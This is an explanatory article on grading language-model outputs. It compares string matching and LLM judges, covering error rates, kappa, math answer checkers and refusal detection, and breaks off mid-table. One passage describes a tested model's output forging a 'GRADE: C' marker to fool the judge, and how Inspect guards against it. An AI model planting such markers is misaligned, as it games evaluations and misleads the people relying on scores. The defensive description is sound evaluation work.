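# String matching and LLM judges as graders of model outputs: how reliable each is, and what paraphrased prompts do to their agreement

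## What are string matching and LLM judges, and what makes a grader reliable?

In a language-model evaluation, automatic grading gives each output a verdict, usually "correct" or "incorrect", without a person reading it. Most automatic grading uses string matching or an LLM judge. In string matching, a program follows fixed rules to find the answer in the output and compare it with the expected text, or to search the output for listed phrases. An LLM judge is a second large language model that receives the output, often with a reference answer (the answer the evaluator takes as correct), and returns a verdict or a score. The tested model is the model under evaluation, and the task prompt is the text it receives.

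Both graders make mistakes, so a benchmark score depends on the grader as well as the tested model. How much it depends on each can change when someone paraphrases the task prompt, rewording it without meaning to change the request. Rewording the judge's own instruction has separate effects.

For example, a prompt might ask what a $4 shirt costs after the shop halves the price, and tell the model to finish with "Final answer: X". The reference answer is "2". Below are three correct replies, with the verdicts of a bare string-matching program and a competent judge.

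| Reply | Text the program extracts | String matching | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of 4 is 2. Final answer: 2 | 2 | correct | correct |
| Half of 4 is 2. Final answer: $2.00 | $2.00 | incorrect | correct |
| The shirt now costs two dollars. | nothing | incorrect | correct |

A model that wrote all three replies would score 33% with one grader and 100% with the other. The "$2.00" reply is a match failure, because the program extracts an answer but wrongly treats it as different from the reference. The "two dollars" reply is a parse failure, because the program finds no answer in the expected layout. Smarter comparison fixes match failures but not parse failures. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) splits the problem the same way, and its example of a failed comparison is "2.00" against "2$".

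Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues object to lowering a score labelled "mathematics" because a model didn't use the format it was told to use. They grant that format compliance, keeping to the layout the prompt asked for, is a real skill and that software that reads model outputs depends on it. One could defend the zero on those grounds, but they think a mathematics score should not include that penalty.

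### String matching, step by step

String matching starts with a prompt that asks the tested model to answer in a particular layout. A program then looks for that layout in the response with a regular expression (regex), a compact notation for text patterns. The widely used open-source toolkit lm-evaluation-harness passes raw responses through a chain of filters and scores only the filtered text. One example in its *Filters* is the pattern `The answer is (\-?[0-9\.\,]+)`, which finds the words "The answer is" and captures what follows: an optional minus sign, then a run of digits, points and commas.

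This pattern captures "42" from "The answer is 42". If the sentence ends with a full stop, the pattern captures "42." because it allows full stops, and "42." is not the same string as "42". A longer example in the same documentation fixes this by requiring the captured text to end in a digit. Neither version captures anything from "The answer is $42".

The next step is normalisation, which removes differences that should not count. The exact-match comparison in lm-evaluation-harness' *Scoring & Metrics* can ignore capitals and punctuation, or delete listed characters such as commas and dollar signs. Inspect, the evaluation toolkit of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has a numeric setting that strips currency symbols and thousands separators before comparing numbers, so it would accept "$2.00". It deliberately keeps the percent sign because, according to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer*,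 "60%" could mean 60 or 0.6. "60%" therefore does not match a reference of 60 unless the evaluator lists both forms. Every normalisation rule involves a similar decision. The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka advises evaluators to set the rules based on the task, before they see which answers the model got wrong.

The last step is the comparison, and "string matching" covers several different kinds. Exact match requires the whole normalised answer to equal the reference. Substring search passes any output that contains the reference. Inspect's version, whose core few lines are printed in UK AISI's *Custom Scorers*, converts both strings to lower case and then checks whether the output contains the reference. This works with any layout, but it also passes "Not Paris, it's Lyon" when the reference is "Paris", and "12" when the reference is "2".

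Phrase lists do not require a reference answer. To detect refusals, for instance, an evaluator lists phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", and the program counts any output containing one of them as a refusal.

Symbolic comparison is used for mathematical answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) points out that a string comparison may reject "1/2" and "0.5" as a match although they are equal. A symbolic grader parses both as mathematical expressions and tests whether they are equivalent. Inspect's version, described in UK AISI's *Standard Scorers*, uses the algebra library SymPy to do this for fractions, roots, sets and matrices. It counts an answer as incorrect if checking it exceeds a time limit, so some errors come from the grader's own limits.

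When the pattern finds no match, Inspect's pattern grader returns "incorrect" and logs the reason as "invalid_response_format", but the headline accuracy counts the output as an ordinary wrong answer. An evaluator can roughly estimate the effect on scores with little effort, because lm-evaluation-harness can apply a strict and a flexible rule to the same stored outputs and print a row of results for each. Any gap between the rows then comes from the grading rules.

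### The judge, step by step

With an LLM judge, the evaluator writes a judge instruction that specifies what the judge must decide and how it must reply. A program adds the question, the tested model's output and usually a reference answer, then sends everything to the judge. The file *R/scorer-model.R* (2025), from the R package vitals, contains a readable example adapted from Inspect. It places the task, the submission and the criterion between markers. The judge must decide whether the submission meets the criterion, explain its reasoning, and then end with "GRADE: C" for correct or "GRADE: I" for incorrect. A related template, for checking whether an output contains a given fact, adds the line "Ignore any differences in style, grammar, or punctuation." This line replaces the normalisation stage, so the judge has to decide which differences are only stylistic.

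A regex then reads the verdict from the judge's reply, so a judge pipeline also ends in string matching and can have parse failures of its own. The judge also reads text that the tested model wrote, which might itself contain "GRADE: C". Plain string matching doesn't have this risk. According to UK AISI's *Model Grading*, Inspect accepts only the last grade in the judge's reply and puts a random code on the markers around each field, so a forged marker inside a submission lacks the code.

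If Inspect can't parse the tested model's answer, it counts the item as incorrect, but if it can't parse the judge's verdict, it leaves the item out of the average. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with four items: one correct, one incorrect, one where the scoring code crashed and one with an unreadable verdict. The reported accuracy is 0.5, because only the first two count. This policy seems right to me, since a failed grader gives no information about the model. But if a judge gives unreadable verdicts mostly on long or difficult outputs, those outputs drop out of the score, and the evaluator has to check the count of unscored items to notice.

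If the evaluator doesn't name a judge, Inspect has the tested model grade its own answers. In lm-evaluation-harness, a regex grader needs only a few lines of configuration, but the evaluator has to write a custom class to use a judge. The example in its *Custom Scorers* leaves the user to supply the function that calls the judge.

Judging an answer against a reference differs from judging its quality without one. With a reference, the judge mainly has to decide whether two texts give the same answer, and it doesn't need to be able to solve the problem. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues gave a judge the question, the candidate answer and the reference, then had 11 people label a sample of the same outputs. The judge and the people agreed 97.5% of the time on average, over 3,212 human labels.

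Without a reference answer, the grading standard has to come from the judge's instructions and the model's training. Evaluators grade this way when they test for flattery, toxicity or refusals, where no single text is the right answer, and when they ask for a quality score. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small judges, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, score replies from 0 to 100 for correctness, clarity and other qualities. Their scores correlated with the average human score at only 0.275 and 0.340, where 1 is a perfect linear match. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used different judges, tasks and measures, so comparing the two studies does not isolate the value of a reference answer. Still, a claim that LLM judges agree with humans is hard to interpret without knowing what the judge was given.

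### Error rates, and why agreement needs a correction

A grader can err in two directions. A false negative is a correct output that the grader marks wrong, and a false positive is a wrong output that it marks correct. Gupta and Joshi define the rates as conditional probabilities:

false negative rate = P(grader rejects | output is correct)

false positive rate = P(grader accepts | output is wrong)

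A false positive rate of 20% means that the grader passes a fifth of the *wrong* outputs, which may be a tiny share of all outputs if the tested model is good. In refusal detection, where the grader looks for refusals instead of correct answers, a false negative is a missed refusal and a false positive is a compliant reply counted as a refusal.

These two rates determine what happens to a benchmark score. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, give the relation, which in terms of correct answers is:

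measured accuracy = (1 − false negative rate) × true accuracy + false positive rate × (1 − true accuracy)

Suppose a string matcher rejects 20% of correct answers and never passes a wrong one. A model with a true accuracy of 70% then scores 56%, and a model with a true accuracy of 80% scores 64%. The models stay in the same order, but the gap between them shrinks from ten points to eight. In general, the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by 1 − false negative rate − false positive rate, a quantity known as Youden's J.

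That result assumes that the grader errs equally often on both models. If the weaker model keeps to the requested format, the grader might reject only 5% of its correct answers, but 25% of the stronger model's because it is wordier. The weaker model would then score 66.5% and the stronger one 60%, which reverses their ranking.

Many evaluators report how often the grader agreed with human labels instead of its false positive and false negative rates. This figure can be very misleading. If people labelled 90 of 100 outputs as correct, a grader that passes every output would agree with them on 90, with a false negative rate of 0% and a false positive rate of 100%.

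Cohen's kappa corrects for this by discounting the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is calculated from how often each grader uses each verdict. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* calls this an "always guess" model, which assumes that both graders give verdicts at random, each at its own usual rate. In the example, the humans say "correct" 90% of the time and the grader says it 100% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90. Observed agreement is also 0.90, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90) = 0. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative kappa means less agreement than chance.

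A grader whose verdicts do depend on the outputs can also agree with the humans on 90 of 100. If it rejects 8 of the 90 correct outputs and passes 2 of the 10 wrong ones, it marks 84 outputs correct. Chance agreement is then 0.9 × 0.84 + 0.1 × 0.16 = 0.772, and kappa is 0.56.

Collot and colleagues criticize kappa because it depends on how common each class is. On a set where half the outputs are correct, the same grader's kappa rises from 0.56 to 0.71, even though its two error rates haven't changed. They argue that correcting for chance is irrelevant when the true labels are known, and prefer balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct outputs accepted and the share of wrong outputs rejected. The grader that passes everything scores 0.5 on that measure, the same as a coin toss.

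In one of their cases, two judges check 1,000 outputs for safety violations, and 8.3% of the outputs contain one. One judge catches 76% of the violations and the other 57%. The judge that misses more has the higher plain accuracy, 0.90 to 0.85, because it raises fewer false alarms among the many harmless outputs, but it has the lower balanced accuracy, 0.75 to 0.81. Their argument is convincing where a settled answer exists. Where the "truth" is one person's opinion of an essay, kappa is still a sensible way to compare two fallible raters, provided the frequency of each verdict is also reported.

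### Three agreements that are easy to confuse

"Agreement" can mean agreement between a grader and humans, between string matching and an LLM judge, or between a judge and itself on a second run. Only agreement with humans is direct evidence that the verdicts are right, and that evidence is only as reliable as the human labels.

*Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), a study of stereotyping in language models, reports three separate checks of its grading. Two of the researchers labelled 150 responses by hand, and their agreement with the judge, GPT-5.4-mini, measured by kappa, was close to their agreement with each other. The researchers also ran 200 responses through the judge a second time and got the same classification for 193. For tasks that a program had graded, they read 200 responses themselves and found three extraction errors.

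When a question has a settled answer and only two verdicts are possible, any disagreement between string matching and an LLM judge means that exactly one of them is wrong. Their disagreement rate therefore can't exceed the sum of their error rates, and a high rate means that at least one grader is poor. A low rate doesn't show that both are reliable, because they may make the same errors. For example, if the reference answer is wrong, both graders pass the same wrong outputs and agree perfectly.

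Judges can share errors with each other as well. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compared three judges with three human annotators on legal reasoning about human rights cases. For comprehensiveness, agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that handles more than two raters, was 0.41 among the judges and 0.09 among the humans. Yet each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the human average, between 0.16 and 0.33. These correlations need cautious reading, because the humans agreed so little that their average was noisy, and no grader could track it closely. On a more concrete question in the same study, whether something occurred in the text, the judges matched the human labels 96–98% of the time.

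### Why a stable grader can be wrong every time

String matching is stable because the same output and the same rules always give the same verdict. The program in the shirt example would reject "$2.00" on every run.

An LLM judge is less stable than string matching because language models usually choose their words with some randomness, controlled by a setting called temperature. UK AISI warns that grades for borderline answers can change from run to run, and that setting the temperature to zero reduces this variation but doesn't always remove it. Repeat agreement is the share of items on which a judge gives the same verdict when sent the same request twice. Inspect's default templates slightly complicate this measurement because the random code on the markers makes each request a little different.

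Low repeat agreement proves that a judge makes errors, but high repeat agreement doesn't prove that it is accurate. If a judge changes its verdict on an item with a settled answer, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong, so a judge that changes 7 verdicts in 200 must have an average error rate of at least 1.75% over the two runs. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) gives the extreme case of a judge that always prefers the first of two replies, which would repeat its verdicts perfectly while ignoring what the replies contain.

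Some real judges come close to this. Norman and colleagues tested 21 of them, showing each pair of replies in both orders to check for position bias. Qwen 3 8B had a repeat reliability of 0.992, among the highest they measured, yet it favored one position about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge. Its kappa with the reference labels was 0.406 on MT-Bench, a set of human preferences, and 0.289 on JudgeBench, whose pairs have an objectively better reply. Other judges can be both stable and accurate. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a repeat reliability of 0.978 on JudgeBench and a kappa of 0.841.

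Tiwari's two judges were also consistent but inaccurate. Each scored 300 replies three times. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the replies and Qwen2.5-7B for 92.3%, but both judges' scores correlated only weakly with human scores. The nine annotators' scores correlated 0.967 with one another on average, so noisy human scoring does not explain the weak correlations. Both judges scored too high, LLaMA-3-8B by 23 points out of 100 and Qwen2.5-7B by nearly 10. These are small, older models, and the size of the error may differ in current ones. Tiwari averaged each judge's three scores before comparing them with the human scores, but averaging cannot remove an error that is the same on every run.

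## How often does string matching misgrade answers, and why?

String matching misgrades roughly one output in nine on multiple-choice questions, one in eight on mathematics, and more than one in four when the model has to copy its answer from a passage. These figures come from Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, who used string matching to grade 36 open-weight models on 15 tasks and compared the results with labels from a large LLM. Almost all the errors were correct answers marked wrong, and most occurred because string matching failed to match the extracted answer to the reference, not because it failed to extract an answer.

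### Where 36 models lost their points

The models ranged from 135 million to 70 billion parameters. Some tasks were multiple choice, such as MMLU, a broad test of exam knowledge, and GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. Others were context extraction, where the model answers a question by quoting a passage, or open-form mathematics, from school word problems to the AIME competition. Every prompt included an instruction to end with "Final answer: X", where X was a letter, an exact span of the passage or a computed solution.

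A regex captured the text after "Final answer:". For multiple choice, the program required an exact match. For mathematics, it used Math-Verify, an open-source checker from Hugging Face that parses expressions. For context extraction, it used ROUGE-L, which measures how many words the answer and the reference share in the same order, with a pass mark of 0.5.

In one parse failure, Llama-3 1B was asked what "ISA" stood for in a passage on psychology. The reference answer was "Identity Structure Analysis (ISA)". The model's reply began "The ISA, or Identity Structure Analysis, is a methodology" and continued correctly, but it never included the words "Final answer", so the regex captured nothing. In one match failure, Falcon-3 7B was given a geometry problem whose answer was 45. It ended with "Final answer:" as instructed but put the number in a LaTeX box, `\( \boxed{45} \)`, and the checker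 rejected it.

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues split each model's change in score between the two kinds of failure. These are some of the largest changes, in percentage points, along with the change for one model that string matching graded almost perfectly.

| Tested model | Tasks | Change in score | From parse failures | From match failures | Change in rank among 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
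| Llama-3 70B | open-form mathematics | −30.4 | −29.0 | −1.4 | down 13.3 |
| Gemma-3 4B | context extraction | −30.8 | 0.0 | −30.8 | down 1.5 |
| Gemma-3 27B | context extraction | −28.7 | 0.0 | −28.7 | down 2.1 |
| Qwen-3 32B | multiple choice | −23.8 | −0.5 | −23.3 | down 17.6 |
| Gemma-3 4B | multiple choice | +0.3 | −0.2 | +0.5 | up 6.2 |

Larger models usually followed the format better, but Llama-3 70B was an exception. Over 60% of its mathematics outputs were unparseable. The rate was 7% on the easy word problems of ASDiv, 92% on the harder MATH set and 100% on both AIME sets. Llama-3 8B's rate on MATH was 18.5%. The 70B model could follow the format, since all its outputs did so on three of the four context-extraction tasks.

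Some parse failures on hard problems are probably unfinished answers, because the researchers cut off every output at 2,048 tokens. Qwen-3 32B gave unparseable outputs on half of the AIME 2024 problems, but parse failures lowered its score by only 6.7 points. A parse failure lowers the score only when the answer was correct, so most of those outputs must have been wrong or incomplete.

The Gemma-3 models followed the format almost perfectly on context extraction, but the three larger ones still lost close to 30 points each. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues attribute such losses largely to wordy answers. ROUGE-L gives these answers low scores when the reference is short. It is usually the harmonic mean of the fraction of the answer's words that match the reference and the fraction of the reference's words that match the answer. If the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "the city of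 Paris", the fractions are 1/4 and 1, the score is 0.4, and the answer fails.

These losses barely moved Gemma-3 in the ranking, because most other models lost a similar amount. On multiple choice, the losses were very uneven. Qwen-3 4B lost 3.2 points and Qwen-3 32B lost 23.8, so string matching hid much of the larger model's advantage. On GPQA alone, Qwen-3 32B lost 38.6 points and fell 26 places. Gemma-3 4B's score was almost exactly right, but it rose six places because models above it fell.

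The EuroLLM models show how this can distort a comparison between two versions of one system. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) presents the largest model in the family, built to cover all 24 official EU languages. In Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' MMLU results, the 22B model missed the required format on 0.4% of questions, compared with 1.2% for the 9B model. Yet string matching lowered the 22B model's score by 12.7 points and the 9B model's by only 1.6, and the larger model fell eight places in the ranking while the smaller rose two. Relying on string matching would therefore underestimate the larger model's lead by about 11 points, and would rank it below the smaller one if its true lead were less than that.

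A further experiment shows that better parsing would help only a little. The researchers kept the regex but sent every output it could not parse to a trained grader. Accuracy rose from 88.8% to 90.5% on multiple choice, from 73.0% to 75.2% on context extraction and from 87.3% to 89.9% on mathematics. When the trained grader judged every output, it reached 97.7%, 89.2% and 93.9%. Regrading only the parse failures therefore closed about a fifth of the gap between the regex and the trained grader on multiple choice, a seventh on context extraction and two fifths on mathematics.

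### The trained grader, and how good the labels are

The "BERT-as-a-Judge" in the paper's title is the trained grader. BERT is an older type of language model that reads a whole text at once and classifies it, without writing a reply. The researchers trained a 210-million-parameter model of this type on about a million examples, each with a question, a candidate answer, a reference and a label. It grades an output in about a fifth of a second on a laptop processor. It can also grade answers that don't follow a set format. A version trained only on formatted answers correctly graded 94.0% of free-form multiple-choice outputs, 84.3% of context-extraction outputs and 93.1% of mathematics outputs.

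Very small general-purpose LLM judges did worse than the regex. Qwen-3 0.6B, with nearly three times as many parameters as the trained grader, was less accurate than string matching on 14 of the 15 tasks. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, it scored 50.2%, compared with 89.0% for the regex. The same model reached 98.1% after training on the grading examples, so its size was not the main obstacle. Qwen-3 14B reached 99.1% without that training. JudgeLM 33B, although larger and trained specifically as a judge, scored only 65.4%. It gives scores from 1 to 10, and the researchers counted anything above 5 as "correct", which may not suit a model trained to rate quality.

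All these accuracies depend on labels from another LLM, Nemotron-Super-v1.5, which is the judge that matched human labels 97.5% of the time. Of its 80 disagreements with the humans, a third were answers that a reader could reasonably have judged either way, and 19% were reading errors by the humans. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues estimate how much the remaining error matters. If a grader's accuracy against the LLM's labels is A, and those labels agree with humans at rate ρ, then:

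accuracy against humans = (2ρ − 1) × A + 1 − ρ

With ρ = 0.975, string matching's 73.0% on context extraction becomes 71.9%, and the trained grader's 89.2% becomes 87.2%. The gap hardly changes.

The formula assumes that the grader's agreement with the LLM's labels is unrelated to whether those labels are right. This is reasonable for a regex but less safe for the trained grader, which learned from Nemotron's labels and may have learned Nemotron's mistakes too. The formula could slightly overstate the trained grader's advantage, but mistakes in 2.5% of the labels can't explain a 16-point lead.

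### Different extraction rules on the same outputs

The 36 models are open-weight and mostly small, but the same problems appeared in a study that included stronger ones. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, tested ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on eight cybersecurity benchmarks. The choice of extraction rule affected the scores of eight models. The median effect was only 1.3 points, but the largest was 79.7. An evaluator could find almost no difference between two rules on several models, then lose most of the next model's score by choosing the wrong rule.

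Sometimes the evaluator's own settings cause the parse failure. RedSage-Bench, one of the benchmarks, stopped each model at its first line break. Qwen3.6 was still reasoning at that point, so the grader received empty outputs. When Berriche and colleagues let the model finish and removed the reasoning before extracting the answer, its score rose by 85.9 points.

### Rule-based checkers for mathematics

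String matching is most likely to work in mathematics, because answers are short and a program can test whether two expressions are equal. Developers also use the same checkers to reward models during training, so grading errors can affect more than benchmark scores.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular checkers on problems from four mathematics datasets. GPT-4o labelled the answers as correct or incorrect, and its labels agreed with those of two human annotators at a kappa of 0.93 on a sample of 1,000. Precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, was 0.99 or higher for every checker on the mathematics sets. Recall, the share of correct answers that the checker accepts (1 minus the false negative rate), varied a lot. The table gives recall on outputs from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a strong reasoning model for its time, and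 adds a set of general-science questions.

| Checker | MATH | DeepscaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Math-Verify | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

The paper's main figure, an average recall of 86%, matches VERL's performance, which mostly compares strings. The other two graders can interpret LaTeX and average 92–93% recall on the mathematics sets. They still reject about one in eight correct answers on Skywork-OR1, and around half on general science, where answers are less uniform.

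Recognising some of the rejected answers as correct requires mathematics. In one case, the reference was C(n, 4), the number of ways to choose four things from n, and the model wrote the equivalent fraction n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24. In another, the reference was π/4 and the model answered 45°, which is the same angle. A program can match the two only if someone has written a rule for converting units.

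Huang and colleagues also found that recall fell as models got stronger. With Math-Verify, it averaged 0.92 for the two long-reasoning models they tested and was higher for the weaker ones. They attribute this to problems that only strong models solve, whose answers tend to be complicated and hard to match. If so, the checker rejects correct answers most often on those problems and understates the gap between strong and weak models.

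*TinyV* (2025) reports a much higher error figure, stating in its abstract that over 38% of model-generated responses in one large mathematics dataset suffer from false negatives. Gupta and Joshi describe the result more narrowly, saying that 38.5% of 226,000 responses the checker had *rejected* were correct. That percentage does not give the false negative rate, which is the share of correct answers that are rejected, unless one also knows how many outputs the checker accepted. Suppose a checker grades 1,000 outputs and never passes a wrong one. If it rejects 400 and 38.5% of those are correct, it has missed 154 of 754 correct answers, a false negative rate of 20%. If it rejects 800, the same percentage means it has missed 308 of 508, or 61%.

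Running each question several times may not average these errors away, because if a reference answer is written in an awkward form, the checker can reject every correct response to that question. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which checker failures on eight responses to the same question had a correlation of 0.53, although the question's difficulty may explain part of that correlation.

### A full stop can change the verdict

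Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested the checkers on 4,990 reference answers instead of a model's outputs. She rewrote the answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, for example by adding a space or writing a fraction with a different LaTeX command. Any rejection of these rewrites is a false negative, so nobody has to label them. She also included rewrites that deliberately made the answer wrong, for a total of 43 kinds, and collected 307,420 verdicts from four checker configurations.

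The four graders accepted 95.2%, 87.3%, 79.9% and 53.8% of the equivalent rewrites. The lowest two figures are both for the Math-Verify library, set to look for LaTeX in one case and plain expressions in the other. These two configurations gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the rewrites. A paper that names Math-Verify without giving this setting therefore omits a detail that can determine whether an answer is marked correct.

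In the LaTeX configuration, the library's default, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the rejections. Both configurations accept `\frac{1}{2}` but reject `\frac{1}{2}.`, the same fraction followed by a full stop. Stripping a trailing full stop is much easier than programming a checker to recognize equivalent algebraic expressions.

The checker that scored 87.3% failed in a different way, by crashing or being unable to parse the input on the other 12.7% of equivalent rewrites. It compares strings, then numbers, then symbolic expressions, and it accepted every rewrite for which it returned a result. An evaluator who records a crash as "incorrect" would mistake it for an error in the comparison.

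The top acceptance rate, 95.2%, belongs to a simple string normaliser, whereas the simple string-based checker was the worst of the three in Huang and colleagues' test. The two are different programs, and they were also scored differently. Xin scored each checker only on the kinds of rewrite it is meant to handle, and the normaliser is meant to handle fewer. It rejected every rewritten set and every unreduced fraction, but those rejections did not count against it. It also benefited from the synthetic references that Xin added to cover rarer forms. Without them, its acceptance rate falls to 87.8%, just behind the 88.3% of the checker that crashes, and the full range narrows to 57.5–88.3%.

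These percentages don't estimate how much accuracy a real model would lose, because Xin's rewrites are more common in her test than in model outputs. A model that never ends an answer with a full stop, for example, would be unaffected by that flaw. But the test explains some of the failures seen in practice. The LaTeX configuration accepted 75.1% of boxed answers and the plain-expression configuration only 8.0%, so whether an answer like Falcon-3's boxed 45 is marked correct can depend on one option in the grading script.

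### When string matching passes wrong answers

False positives are much rarer than false negatives. Their frequency can be calculated from Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' results, because the two kinds of error add up to the total disagreement with the labels, and false negatives minus false positives equals the drop in the models' scores. Averaged over the 36 models on MMLU, string matching disagreed with 11.9% of the labels and lowered scores by 10.9 points, which implies that 11.4% of outputs were false negatives and 0.5% were false positives. The same calculation gives false positive rates of about 1.3% on CoQA, a context-extraction task, and 0.3% on MATH.

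These figures are shares of all outputs, so the rate among *wrong* outputs is higher. High precision can also make false positives among wrong outputs look rarer than they are. On Skywork-OR1, Math-Verify had a precision of 0.988 and a recall of 0.877. If 800 of 1,000 outputs were correct, it would accept about 702 of them and 9 of the 200 wrong ones, a false positive rate of more than 4%. That rate is still low, which fits Gupta and Joshi's conclusion that rule-based answer checkers fail mostly by rejecting correct answers. They cite one with 10.4% false negatives and no false positives on MATH-500, where an LLM verifier erred more often by accepting wrong answers.

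The rates are low partly because the extraction rules were strict. An evaluator who wants fewer parse failures can let the program fall back on any answer-like text, such as the first capital letter between A and D. If a model then writes "B looks tempting, but it ignores friction, so I choose C," the program extracts B. If B is the reference answer, the output is marked correct even though the model chose C. With four options, a rule that in effect picks a letter at random from a wrong output will mark it correct a quarter of the time.

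Even with the stricter rules, string matching scored some weak models too high on hard multiple-choice questions. Apertus 8B's GPQA score was 5.8 points too high, and by the calculation above, about 7% of all its outputs were false positives. Some of these may be labelling errors, since Nemotron's labels differed from the human ones on 2.7% of the GPQA sample. Others could be outputs that argue for one option but end with the letter of another, so it is debatable which is the model's answer.

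Keyword rules are more likely to pass wrong answers because, like substring search, they check only whether certain words appear. Substring search passes "Not Paris, it's Lyon" when the correct answer is Paris. Requiring more keywords does not fix this, since "Anna paid Ben" and "Ben paid Anna" contain the same words, and a long answer that mentions every plausible candidate will satisfy almost any list. Phrase lists used to detect refusals have the same weakness.

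Word-overlap scores can also pass wrong answers. If the reference is "the drug was approved in 1998" and the model writes "the drug was not approved in 1998", ROUGE-L gives 0.92 because all six reference words appear in the same order. The same measure fails "the city of Paris" when the reference is "Paris".

Numerical tolerance produces a more predictable error. The checker in Xin's audit that sometimes crashed also treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than 0.01% of the reference, so it should accept an off-by-one answer whenever the reference is at least 10,000. Xin found that it accepted every off-by-one answer at or above that threshold and rejected every one below it, so the 16% false positive rate for the whole test doesn't describe either group. A tolerance meant for rounded decimals is unsuitable for questions that ask for an exact count, such as the number of ways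 to arrange a set of objects.

### Is following the format a skill worth scoring?

One can argue that following a required format is a real skill, and that string matching is right to penalise models that lack it. The instruction to write "Final answer: X" was clear and most models followed it, so on this view Llama-3 70B deserved to lose its 30 points.

The defence is reasonable for parse failures but covers few match failures. Falcon-3 wrote "Final answer:" and gave the right number, and the prompt hadn't forbidden a LaTeX box or a full stop. The wordy context-extraction answers are a harder case, because the prompt did ask for an exact span and a longer one arguably disobeys it. But several spans of a passage can answer the same question, and the prompt doesn't specify which one the reference uses.

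A benchmark score is also a poor measure of format compliance, because a format error lowers the score only when the answer is correct. Llama-3 70B failed to follow the required format on every problem in both AIME sets. It lost 33.3 points on the 2024 set but only 10.0 on the 2025 set, because it had solved more of the 2024 problems.

Requiring a format can also change which ability is tested. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues compared the usual prompt, which lets the model reason before its final line, with a strict one that allows only the final line. Average accuracy on GSM8K's word problems fell from 73.6% to 43.1% under the strict prompt because the models could no longer write out their working. With no format instruction, accuracy was again 73.6%. On CoQA, even the usual prompt seemed to lower accuracy, which averaged 76.5% with it and 86.7% with no format instruction.

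Few benchmarks are meant to test this skill. Berriche and colleagues found that none of the eight cybersecurity benchmarks they studied was intended to measure output format. Evaluators who care about the skill can test it directly. *EuroLLM-22B*, for example, reports results on IFEval, a set of prompts with explicit instructions such as avoiding a certain word, separately from results on knowledge and mathematics.

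The defence is strongest when the evaluator is choosing a model for software that will parse the model's outputs with a particular regex, because an answer the regex can't parse is useless to that software, however good its content. The evaluator should then grade with the same regex and the exact prompt the software will use, since rewording the prompt can change how often the model follows the expected format.

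## How well do phrase lists and judges detect refusals?

Phrase lists can miss many refusals when the outputs come from a wide range of models. In one check against human labels, a list of 31 phrases found 53 of 94 refusals, while a judge trained for the task found 87. Judges fail in other ways. Some small ones agree with a stronger judge on most outputs but almost never report that a model complied.

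Safety evaluations count how often a model refuses harmful requests, where a high rate is the goal. They also count refusals of harmless requests that sound alarming, such as "How do I kill a Python process?", which are faults known as over-refusals. A grader that misses refusals therefore makes a model look less safe on harmful requests and more helpful on harmless ones.

*Measuring What Matters* (2025) describes three common ways to detect refusals: searching for listed phrases, running a classifier trained on refusals, and prompting a general-purpose LLM judge.

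### What a phrase list counts

With a phrase list, any output that contains none of the phrases counts as compliance. The invented replies below respond to a harmless request, "Write a glowing review of a café I've never visited." The list contains "I'm sorry" and "I cannot".

| Reply | Phrase found | Phrase list | Human reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| I'm sorry, but I won't write a fake review. | I'm sorry | refusal | refusal |
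| Reviews help most when the writer has been there. Why not stop by this weekend? | none | compliance | refusal |
| I'm sorry you haven't made it there yet! Here's your review: "Wonderful coffee and friendly staff." | I'm sorry | refusal | compliance |
| "I cannot praise this café enough. The cinnamon buns alone are worth the trip." | I cannot | refusal | compliance |

Adding "Why not" to the list would catch the second reply, but it would also flag a lot of ordinary advice. Small differences in spelling or punctuation can also prevent a match. "I cannot" doesn't match "I can't", and "I'm sorry" with a straight apostrophe doesn't match the version with a curly one unless the program normalises apostrophes.

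*SORRY-Bench* (2024), a benchmark built on 440 unsafe requests, defines refusal by content instead of wording. A reply that gives substantial help counts as fulfilment even if it opens with an apology. Anything else is a refusal, even if it begins "Sure, here is my response". On 4,400 outputs that people had labelled by this definition, a phrase list's agreement with the human labels had a kappa of 0.37, compared with 0.79 for GPT-4o and 0.81 for a 7B Mistral model trained on 2,640 other labels. Some outputs merely repeated the request or made no sense, which the benchmark counts as refusal but a phrase list would count as compliance.

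### Two checks against human labels

Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, compared three graders on 200 responses from 32 models. Two annotators labelled each response as refusal or compliance. They agreed on 90.5% of responses (kappa 0.81) and settled the rest by discussion, labelling 94 as refusals in total. In the table, precision and recall are for refusals, and the last column is calculated from them.

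| Grader | Agreement with humans | Kappa | Precision | Recall | Refusals reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
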